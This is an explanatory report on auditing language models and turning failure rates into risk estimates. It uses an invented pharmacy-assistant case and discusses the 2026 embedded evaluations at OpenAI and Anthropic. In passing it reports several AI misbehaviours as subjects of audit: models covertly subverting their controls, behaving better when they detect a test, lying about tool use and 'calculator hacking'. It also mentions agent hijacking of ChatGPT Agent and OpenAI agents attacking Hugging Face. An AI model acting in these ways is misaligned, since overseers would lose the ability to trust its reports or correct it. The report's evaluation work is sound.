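# Auditing language models and turning the results into risk estimates

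## What a language-model audit is and what counts as risk

A large language model is a neural network that developers train on a large body of text until it can continue almost any passage a user gives it. Companies build chatbots, coding tools and customer-service assistants on such models. In an audit of a language model, or of a product that contains one, a qualified person systematically uses evidence to check the system, or the organisation behind it, against stated claims or standards. Much of the work is finding out how the product fails. A risk estimate quantifies how often those failures will hurt someone, how badly, and how uncertain both figures are.

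Language-model auditing borrows from older practices, and *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) compares it with the auditing of company accounts. The paper's definition also requires the process to be independent and the auditor to report the findings to the people with a stake in them. It distinguishes compliance audits from risk audits. In a compliance audit, the auditor checks a system against a fixed rule. New York City, for instance, requires independent audits of companies that use AI in employment decisions. In a risk audit, the auditor asks more openly what could go wrong and how to control it. Mökander and colleagues thought compliance audits alone were too weak for language models, partly because few standards existed in 2023 and partly because one model serves so many purposes that no single sector's rules fit it. The European Union now has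 a code of practice for general-purpose AI, so the shortage of standards is less acute, but one model still serves many purposes.

Evaluation is a broader term that covers any activity that measures properties of a model or system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, asking a chatbot 500 dosage questions and counting the errors is an evaluation, while checking a company's statement that a pharmacist reads every flagged conversation is verification. A benchmark is a common evaluation tool that consists of a fixed set of inputs and their desired outputs. In red teaming, testers search for inputs or situations that make the system misbehave. All of these methods produce evidence, but an audit also requires someone qualified to assess that evidence against a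 claim or standard and report a conclusion.

The model is the trained network, and the system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters and users. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of examining one part and drawing a conclusion about the whole, and Mökander and colleagues propose separate audits for the developer, the model and the application. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Auditing Algorithmic Risk* describes the case of Tessa, a wellness chatbot that the company X2AI built and the National Eating Disorders Association, an American non-profit, offered on its website. The association took Tessa down in May 2023, amid controversy over screenshots in which the chatbot recommended, among other things, a "safe daily calorie deficit". That is ordinary advice for many dieters, but it can make an eating disorder worse. A tester who looked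 at the model without considering its users would have had no reason to mark the answer as a failure.

### Why language models are harder to audit

Most earlier language-processing programs did one task each. A toxicity classifier, for example, takes an online comment and returns a score for how abusive it is. An auditor collects a few thousand comments, asks people to label them, and counts how often the program's scores don't match the labels. The same comment normally gets the same score every time, and the count stays roughly valid until the company changes the program or commenters change their habits.

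Almost none of this holds for a language model. Its output is open-ended text, so there is no short list of right answers to compare it with. An answer about a painkiller can begin correctly and still include dangerous advice a few sentences later. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) describes the spaces of possible inputs and outputs as extremely high-dimensional, so a tester can't try every input.

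The same question can also get a safe answer one time and a dangerous one the next, because at each step the model assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of text and the software usually draws one of them at random. If a question produces dangerous advice in one of every 200 answers on average, a tester who asks it ten times has about a 95 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous advice (0.995¹⁰ ≈ 0.951).

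According to MIT Sloan Management Review, language models are hard to audit mainly because people use them for so many tasks, not because they are technically complex. Accuracy can vary widely even within one use, such as medication advice. *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a comparison of physicians with ChatGPT, cites earlier studies that put ChatGPT's accuracy on medication questions anywhere from 26 to 100 per cent. In one study ChatGPT beat clinical pharmacists by 79 per cent to 66, but the questions were multiple-choice with four options. The physicians' comparison used real queries, 97 per cent of them about a particular patient, and ChatGPT did badly on them. These studies tested older versions of ChatGPT, so the percentages are dated, but the spread is still a reason not to quote a single accuracy figure for a model on medicines.

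Finally, the audited system and its use keep changing. Developers replace models, product teams rewrite instructions, and users ask new things. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and they want every conclusion to state the conditions under which it holds.

A measured failure rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists five things that together determine the rate: the model, the procedure for drawing out the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat model (who might cause harm, with what aims, resources and access) and the way the tester samples. Changing any of the last four changes the rate, sometimes by a lot, even though the model stays the same. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the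 medical literature, reports a study in which emotional manipulation and adversarial prompts raised the rate of dangerous medical misinformation without warnings from 6.2 per cent to as much as 37.5 per cent.

### An invented case: the pharmacy assistant

From here on, the calculation uses an invented example. A pharmacy chain runs a language-model assistant that answers customers' questions in 1,000,000 conversations a month. The audit is concerned with dangerous dosage advice, meaning the wrong amount, the wrong interval, or a dose that is unsafe for the particular customer. The chain wants its auditor to estimate how many injuries to expect each month and how uncertain that estimate is.

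The worry in the example is real. The same medical review notes that users may get direct recommendations on doses and drug interactions from systems that lack the users' full clinical data. The review doesn't give a single verdict, because the danger varies with the task and the model. In a 2026 study of 25 patient questions about haemorrhoids, for example, no model gave directly harmful advice.

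The invented chain did not train its model, which limits what its auditor can vouch for. Brundage and colleagues, who write about the developers of the most capable models, say that an audit of a company using another developer's model is fully credible only if someone has audited that model too.

### Risk as a product of three terms

In everyday speech risk can mean a hazard, a probability or a loss. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, use a definition from older high-risk industries, in which risk is harm that arises from a sequence of events:

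risk = frequency of triggering events × probability that a trigger leads to harm × size of the harm

In the invented case, the triggering event is a conversation in which the assistant gives dangerous dosage advice. Its frequency is 1,000,000 conversations a month times the share that contain such advice. The probability of harm is the chance that the customer acts on the advice, no pharmacist or package leaflet stops them, and the dose injures them. The size of the harm ranges from a day of nausea to death. If the chain only wants a count of injuries, each injury counts as one, and the auditor has to report severity separately.

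Now suppose that the model's developer advertises a score of 99 per cent on a benchmark of dosage questions. We can't infer from the 1 per cent error rate that 10,000 of the million conversations each month are dangerous, because many customers never ask about doses, and those who do may ask questions much easier or much harder than the benchmark's. Not all wrong answers are dangerous, either. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticises benchmarks in general because accuracy measures the proportion of correct answers, not the size of the errors. A tenfold overdose and a harmlessly low dose of a vitamin each count as one wrong answer.

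Once those problems are corrected, the auditor has the frequency of dangerous advice, which is one of three terms in the risk estimate. As an illustration, assume that frequency is 1 conversation in 10,000, or 100 a month, though no audit has measured it. If one in 50 of those conversations ends in an injury, the chain should expect two injuries a month. With the same benchmark score of 99 per cent, it should expect twenty if one in five does.

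An attack success rate is the share of attack goals that a judge counts as achieved, under a stated number of attempts and a stated rule for success. If red-teamers get dangerous dosage advice out of the assistant for 40 per cent of their goals, that figure is the probability of success given that somebody attacks in the same way and with the same persistence. It does not apply to an ordinary question, such as a parent's about a child's fever medicine. An auditor can use it to help estimate the probability of a deliberate misuse scenario, but would still need to know how many people try and what happens afterwards.

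Kaur also objects that a test result may not show whether a model is safe, even when that is all the tester wants to know. If an attack works on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 90 per cent of safe ones, its success or failure gives no evidence about which kind of model is being tested. An attack that works on 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones is far more informative, because a failed attempt is nine times as probable with a safe model as with an unsafe one. Readers can't tell these two attacks apart if a report gives only the success rate on unsafe models. Kaur concludes that testers should state which propositions a given test can support, not that safety tests are worthless.

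The best evidence that test scores and outcomes can differ comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study, had 1,298 people work through medical scenarios with help from either a language model or a source of their own choosing. The models alone identified the relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than the control group. Neither benchmarks nor trials with simulated patients predicted this failure. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and newer ones may get better information from their users. The pharmacy chain's customers could raise the risk by not mentioning the other medicine they take, or lower it by ignoring a bad answer.

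Multiplying three terms suits only some harms. Murray and colleagues restrict their method to harms that follow a traceable chain of events, as an overdose does, and make no claim about diffuse harms such as disruption of the labour market.

### Chance and ignorance

Even if the auditor knew that the chain's true average was two injuries a month, the number would still vary from month to month. If injuries happen independently, their number follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare independent events, and the chance of exactly k injuries in a month is e^(−2) × 2^k / k!. About 14 per cent of months would then have no injuries, and about 5 per cent would have five or more. This chance variation is called aleatoric uncertainty. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) illustrates it with a fair coin, which a forecaster can't predict with more than 50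 per cent accuracy even with extra information.

The auditor does not know the average. It might be 0.4, two or twenty. The auditor may have tested too little, tested on the wrong questions, or had to guess how customers behave. This lack of knowledge is called epistemic uncertainty, and more or better evidence can reduce it.

A manager who confuses chance variation with an error in the estimated average will misread the record. One month without injuries is weak evidence of safety, since a system that injures two people a month on average will have such a month about one time in seven. Chance matters less over a year, when the expected total is 24 and the actual count will usually be within about five of that. An error in the estimated average doesn't even out over time. If the true average is twenty a month and the estimate was two, practically every month will be far above the forecast.

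The border between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is partly the auditor's choice. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* points out that aleatoric uncertainty is often whatever the analyst has decided not to predict. If an auditor pools all conversations, the difference between a question about paracetamol and one about a blood thinner is treated as chance. Sorting the conversations by drug lets the auditor measure part of that difference. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the two-way split too crude for language models, though still useful as a foundation. The split is useful for an audit because it separates the uncertainty that more testing can reduce from the uncertainty that the chain will have to accept.

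*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) explains that observed frequencies cannot fully express a lack of knowledge. Risk scientists therefore often use subjective probabilities, which express how uncertain an assessor is given the evidence, and add a note on the strength of the knowledge behind them. Two auditors might both report two injuries a month, one after reading 200,000 real conversations and tracing what happened to the customers, the other after asking 300 test questions and making an informed guess. The chain should act differently on the two reports, because the second auditor's knowledge is weaker even if the methods were sound.

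### The steps of an audit

The auditor of the pharmacy assistant first sets the question, the scope and the access. The auditor then measures failures in a sample of ordinary conversations, red-teams the system for failures that the sample would miss, and decides which outputs count as dangerous. Next, the auditor calculates a range around the failure rate, projects the results to a million conversations, and estimates how many failures end in injury. The written report follows Brundage and colleagues' list. It gives the scope, the assurance level (a grade for how much access and checking support the conclusion), the conclusions and the reasoning, the conditions under which they hold, and recommendations for repair. After release, the auditor compares the forecast with what happens to customers.

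## Setting the question, the scope and the auditor's access

The pharmacy chain's managers will probably begin by asking whether the assistant is safe. An auditor can't test that, because the question leaves open what counts as unsafe, which uses matter and how much danger the chain would accept. A testable claim settles these points by naming the failure, the population of uses, the version of the system, the period and the tolerable rate. For the invented chain, the auditor could write:

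> From 1 January to 31 March 2027, release 3.2 of the assistant gives dangerous dosage advice in no more than 1 in 10,000 of the conversations that customers start.

The population is every conversation that a customer starts, including those that aren't about doses. If one conversation in ten is about a dose, the claim allows 1 dangerous conversation in 1,000 among those, so an auditor who tests only dosage questions has to compare the result with that figure. The claim counts conversations, not answers, so a customer who gets the same wrong dose three times in one chat adds one failure. Deliberate attackers are probably a tiny part of this population, so the chain needs a separate claim about them.

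"Release 3.2" has to mean a particular model with particular instructions, filters and drug database. If the developer swaps in a new model in February, the claim no longer describes what customers are using. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption stops holding. The dates matter because customers ask about different medicines in the flu season and the hay fever season.

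The chain has to choose the tolerable rate, but the auditor can show what follows from the choice. Suppose the chain will accept at most two expected injuries a month, and keep the earlier assumption that one dangerous conversation in 50 ends in an injury. Then:

tolerable rate = tolerable injuries ÷ (conversations × chance of injury per dangerous conversation) = 2 ÷ (1,000,000 × 1/50) = 1 in 10,000

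If one dangerous conversation in five ends in an injury, the limit falls to 1 in 100,000. The limit should be calculated this way before anyone tests the assistant, because a manager who has already seen the result can pick a limit that the assistant meets.

Auditors of the most capable models start from vaguer worries than a wrong dose, but they can break those into claims too. Apollo Research, a lab that evaluates AI models for safety risks, has agreed to examine whether models at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, try to subvert the methods that keep them under control. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,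 quotes OpenAI's wording of these as claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. It specifies a population and implies a tolerable rate of zero, so a single confirmed attempt would refute it. Another claim, that "strong" evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion, is looser because someone still has to decide which tests are strong.

### The company, the model and the application

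An auditor also has to decide what to examine. Mökander and colleagues divide auditing into three layers: governance audits, model audits and application audits.

A governance audit examines the company that designs and distributes the model. In the pharmacy case, it could show whether the developer tests a new version before sending it to customers, who has the authority to stop a release, and what happens to complaints. It can't show how often the model gets a dose wrong.

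Mökander and colleagues place the model audit after pre-training, the model's initial training, and before release. The audit can find weaknesses that many products built on the model may share, such as a tendency to confuse milligrams with micrograms. But companies then adapt the model for their own purposes, often with a much smaller set of examples, and its performance on a specific task can be hard to predict. A model audit therefore can't establish whether the chain's claim about its own customers is true.

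That takes an application audit, which examines the finished product in its setting. But the auditor may not be able to tell whether the model, the instructions or the drug database caused a wrong answer. Mökander and colleagues want the results of each audit to inform the others. If the model audit finds confusion over micrograms, for example, the application auditor should ask more questions about medicines prescribed in micrograms.

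Even so, a failure can arise where one component passes information to another. Brundage and colleagues' warning about abstraction errors covers such failures, because they trace risk to how digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices interact. Suppose the invented chain's app stores customers' weights in pounds and the assistant reads them as kilograms. The assistant would treat a 20-kilogram child as weighing 44 kilograms, and a dose calculated by weight would be 2.2 times too high. The app's supplier would find no fault in the app, nor would the model's developer find any in the model's arithmetic. A test of the whole product can also miss the error if the testers use new accounts with no stored weight. The auditor therefore has to list the suppliers and test what their components pass to each other.

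OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way. They then combined the flaws with an agent hijacking attack, in which an outsider takes control of what the AI agent does. The combination worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using. A security team that looked only at the software, or a model tester who looked only at the model, might well have dismissed both flaws as harmless.

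### What each kind of access allows

Anyone can question the pharmacy assistant through its public interface and count the dangerous answers. This is enough to find failures and, with a good sample, may be enough to estimate their rate. Brundage and colleagues report that most outside assessments of AI developers rely on public information and public products. They consider this insufficient because outsiders can't see the exact conditions of a company's own tests, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

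A refusal at the public interface may mean that the model can't produce the dangerous answer, or only that a filter blocked it, in which case the protection fails once someone gets round the filter. Testers can tell which if they have a version without the filter. TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how OpenAI gave the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, modified models with some safeguards lifted. The institute, which was looking for ways to misuse the models in biology, also had access to internal policy documents and to the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. By OpenAI's account, this work produced more than a dozen vulnerability reports. A failure rate measured on an unprotected model doesn't apply to the public product, so the auditor has to report separate rates for each.

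Internal documents let an auditor compare what a company concluded with the evidence it had. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has negotiated such access at OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce staff will review selected tests for deception and similar behaviour, a large number of transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. An auditor who saw only the finished safety document could check its argument but not whether the company had left out unfavourable transcripts.

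An auditor needs training records to check claims about how a model was trained. For example, it is hard to judge from the finished model whether training encouraged it to subvert its controls, because it may behave well in tests for other reasons. Apollo Research will receive training data, records of changes that OpenAI made during training, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved along the way. By comparing checkpoints, an auditor can see roughly when a behaviour appeared and then look at what the model was learning at the time.

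Staff interviews are useful because employees know which questions the auditor has failed to ask. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, makes this point in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). For instance, a pharmacist who reads the assistant's flagged conversations might mention that customers keep sending photos of their medicine boxes, when no test question included a photo.

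Auditors also need enough time to use their access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the attack. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had six days on site in total. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than human researchers'.

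### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of the most capable models' developers.

AAL-1 corresponds to best practice in January 2026, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a baseline for all developers of such models. At the lower levels, an auditor can mainly assess the properties of a particular system and has to rely heavily on what the company supplies. In the pharmacy case, the auditor would have to trust the pharmacy chain's claims that the test version is the one customers use and that the conversation logs are complete.

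At AAL-2, the auditor sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and examines risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues set this as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art. For example, the auditor might hold test conversations on the live service and check that they appear in the logs, rather than take the chain's word about the logs.

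At AAL-3, the auditor relies on fewer assumptions across the full range of a company's systems and processes. At AAL-4, the auditor can rule out any deception by the company that is large enough to affect the conclusion. Neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, so even the best audit today cannot rule out that the company misled the auditor. An auditor who reports a failure rate should state this doubt separately, because a larger sample from doctored logs would make a wrong estimate look more precise.

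### The embedded assessments of 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, committed to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed a voluntary White House accord that calls for outside assessment. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says such evaluators can observe models during training, speak to staff directly and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

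On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

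OpenAI named its first four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They are Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a lab that studies what happens inside models as they compute their answers. Their assignments differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Assignment at OpenAI | Material available |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, approved staff |
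| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Checkpoints, records of the model's attempts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests (tests of whether models behave as intended) | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Internal models and systems |

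Apollo Research has six people and four months, and Transluce has six weeks from early December. METR can set its own priorities within a single training run, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this scope is narrower than METR proposed. OpenAI and METR have agreed only provisionally on a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as promising access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code and discussions with engineers.

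Critics replied that this was far less than Altman had promised. Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio that only two assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read staff messages on Slack. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, answered that the company was giving assessors access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI also said that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The critics are right about the level of access, since Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI's answer is a reason to wait for the next round of agreements before deciding whether it has abandoned the promise.

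The choice of what to audit is a more serious limitation than the missing Slack account. As thezvi points out, none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. In Mökander and colleagues' terms, OpenAI has commissioned several partial model audits but no governance audit. Even if these audits produce excellent evidence about a model's behaviour, outsiders may not know whether anyone at the company would act on it.

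### Who pays, who chooses the tests and who publishes

An auditor who depends on the company under audit has a reason to please it. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial relationships and observe a cooling-off period when they move between a developer and an audit firm, in either direction. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company can't shop around for a favourable auditor.

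A hypothetical example shows how much such shopping can weaken a pass as evidence of safety. Suppose a safe system passes an audit 90 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 30 per cent of the time, so a pass is three times as probable with a safe system. If the company commissions three independent audits and publishes only a favourable one, the unsafe system gets at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent, and the safe one almost always does. The published pass is then only about 1.5 times as probable with a safe system, even though each auditor was honest and competent.

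Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and supplies devices and workspace. This removes the pressure a fee could create, but a nonprofit can work unpaid only while someone else funds it. Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, will evaluate Claude models. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Anthropic's own criteria say that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A joint venture on that scale will make financial and operational independence harder to demonstrate. Goodfire's position is awkward for a different reason, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thinks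 the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

Control over the tests can matter as much as money. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and criteria, not just validate the ones a company has picked. At OpenAI, Transluce can use some of its own tests and ask for more access during the audit, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and its approval is needed for the staff Transluce sends. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers can then at least see where OpenAI limited the audit, which a list of completed tests would not show.

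The companies have pushed hardest on publication. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaking trade secrets, and that Anthropic had since become more open in the talks. Under the terms that Anthropic announced, it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. OpenAI's terms are tighter in one important respect, because Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce otherwise controls the text of its report, subject to redactions, and the complete version goes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's agreement doesn't let OpenAI redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

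Companies also want time to fix problems before auditors publish their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors include such a delay. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if the report describes only the repaired system, readers won't learn how the company let the flaw through.

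The most bitter disagreement is over what employees may tell an assessor. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The three say the new assessment terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. Balesni asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

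These accounts don't show whether the dismissals were fair, but outsiders can assess the rules on interviews. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, although they can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI replies that assessors may ask to speak to further employees. Requiring confirmation protects readers from rumour. But an employee who thinks managers are ignoring a danger can't raise it with the assessors without those managers knowing, and three colleagues recently lost their jobs over contact with outsiders. Thezvi expects this to discourage people from talking, which seems very likely.

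The invented pharmacy chain can avoid much of this trouble because its contract is simpler. The chain pays a fixed fee whatever the result and lets the auditor draw the sample of conversations. It has two weeks to correct factual errors in the draft but no say over the conclusion. It provides the conversation logs, the assistant's instructions and filter settings, a copy of the assistant with the filters off, and private interviews with its pharmacists. It can't provide the training records, which belong to the model's developer. The auditor therefore states in the claim that the developer has promised not to change the model before 31 March, and that nobody has checked this promise.

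## Measuring failures in ordinary use

A failure rate is the share of uses in a stated population that involve a defined failure. A test can estimate this rate only if its inputs resemble what users ask, in about the same proportions. For a product already in use, the most direct method is to randomly sample conversations from the logs and check the system's answers.

The auditor should sample the same unit that the claim counts, which for the pharmacy chain is the conversation. If the auditor sampled single messages, a conversation with thirty customer messages would have thirty times the chance of being selected as a conversation with one, so long conversations would be overrepresented.

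Auditors can take extra conversations on a risky topic, provided that they correct for it afterwards. Suppose one in ten conversations with a bank's chatbot is about a loan. An auditor reads 1,000 loan conversations and 1,000 others, and finds 20 failures among the loan conversations and 1 among the rest. Pooling them gives 21 in 2,000, or 1.05 per cent, which is far too high because loans make up half the sample and only a tenth of real traffic. Weighting each topic by its real share gives:

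0.1 × 2% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 0.29%

Logs leave out customers who gave up on the assistant and those whose data the company isn't allowed to use. The logs also show only how the current version behaves, so they aren't direct evidence of how next month's model will behave.

### Written tests and public benchmarks

A written test suite can cover dangers that rarely come up. Patients with arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it daily can kill them. A pharmacist can write fifty questions about it even if customers mention it only once a month. But the failure rate on those questions depends on what the pharmacist chose to ask, so it is a poor estimate of how often customers get bad advice from the model.

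Models can fail far more often on difficult test sets than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that model, includes a set of difficult conversations from real traffic, built around cases that earlier models had handled badly. GPT-5.5 broke the harassment policy in 17.8 per cent of the relevant conversations. On conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, OpenAI estimated a rate of 0.056 per cent, about 300 times lower. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult set don't represent average traffic. The lower figure doesn't account for the product's other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the rate in the actual product to be lower still.

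Choosing difficult prompts can also distort comparisons between models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower refusal rates for two older models on a set of attack prompts, as expected, because attackers designed the prompts to beat earlier models. Part of a new model's lead on such a test may come from the choice of prompts.

Public benchmarks let outsiders compare models on the same questions without seeing anyone's logs. But they leave out a given product's instructions and customers, and their scores often aren't failure rates. HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark of health conversations, awards points for what an answer contains, so long answers can score higher. GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5 by 64.2 points to 63.1 on the raw score, but after OpenAI adjusted for length, GPT-5 led by 57.7 to 50.9.

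Settings matter too, because many models can spend more or less effort on reasoning before they answer. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra gave each score as the highest the model achieved at any effort level, and that two Stanford researchers criticised the company for not always explaining its tests properly. A maximum helps show what a model can do, but most customers won't use the best setting for every question. For the safety tests in its August update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the lowest reasoning settings because they reflect the vast majority of use. An auditor of ordinary use should test with the settings that customers get.

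### Replaying old conversations on a new model

A developer can estimate a new model's failure rate before release by having it continue old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI samples real ChatGPT conversations, cuts each one off after a user's message and has the new model write the next answer. Another model grades that answer against fixed instructions. After release, OpenAI grades real traffic the same way and compares the results with the forecast.

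They tracked 20 kinds of failure and analysed about 1.3 million conversations in all. The table below gives some results for GPT-5.4, in failures per 100,000 answers. "Calculator hacking" means the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

| Failure | Previous model's observed rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
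| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. That is precise enough to be useful for most safety decisions. But the forecast for calculator hacking was 21 times too low, and Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method for now. Grading mistakes also affect the forecast and the outcome in much the same way, so a close match doesn't prove that either number is right.

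The forecast also has to be more accurate than a simple alternative, which is to assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one. Replay was closer for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score across all 20 was no better. It was closer for 8 of the 11 failures whose rate had changed by at least half, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate had stayed about the same. Nobody knows before release which rates will change, so this pattern can't be used to decide which forecasts to trust.

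Replay predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's difficult prompts did. Across three releases, replay correctly predicted whether a type of forbidden content would become more or less common in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the difficult prompts. The researchers made the forecasts for two of those releases in retrospect. For GPT-5.4, they revised the forecasts after release but froze them before looking at the outcomes.

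To find the source of the errors, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. If the replay had reproduced the live product exactly, the rates would have matched apart from chance. They didn't, and this mismatch explained most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked contributed less to the errors.

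Tools are especially hard to reproduce, because a coding agent may read files or contact websites that have since changed. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses. When they gave the imitator the original record, the old code and examples of past responses, a model trying to pick out the real session chose the imitation 49.5 per cent of the time, close to guessing. Without those materials, the figure was only 11.6 per cent. In a later OpenAI simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

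Replay has an advantage over most written tests because models rarely identify it as a test. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled 5.1 per cent of replayed ones and 5.4 per cent of real ones as tests. For the traditional tests, the figure was at least 98.9 per cent. A model that detects a test may behave better than usual, which would lower the measured failure rate.

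Replay covers only part of real use. It tests a single answer from the new model, and the earlier answers in the conversation come from the old one. The conversation might have gone differently with the new model, although early experiments with several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. The sample also excludes business accounts, conversations with attached files and users who haven't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. OpenAI doesn't expect replay to measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages.

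Outside auditors usually don't have a developer's logs. Williams and colleagues tried replacing them with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Using WildChat, they identified the better of two models only 63.9 per cent of the time, when guessing would be right half the time. An outsider could use WildChat to spot a failure that occurs ten times too often, but it is unreliable for choosing between two similar models. Its users were talking to ChatGPT, so the data may be less useful for auditing other companies' products.

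Replay results from different reports may not be comparable, because the replay procedure can change between them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the card for GPT-5.5 gave the equivalent of 56. Most of that difference probably comes from the procedure, since OpenAI found no significant change in harassment when it replayed both models with the same new procedure. OpenAI had changed the procedure so much that it couldn't fairly check the older forecasts against what happened, and such checks are the main reason to trust the method.

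### Changing only one detail

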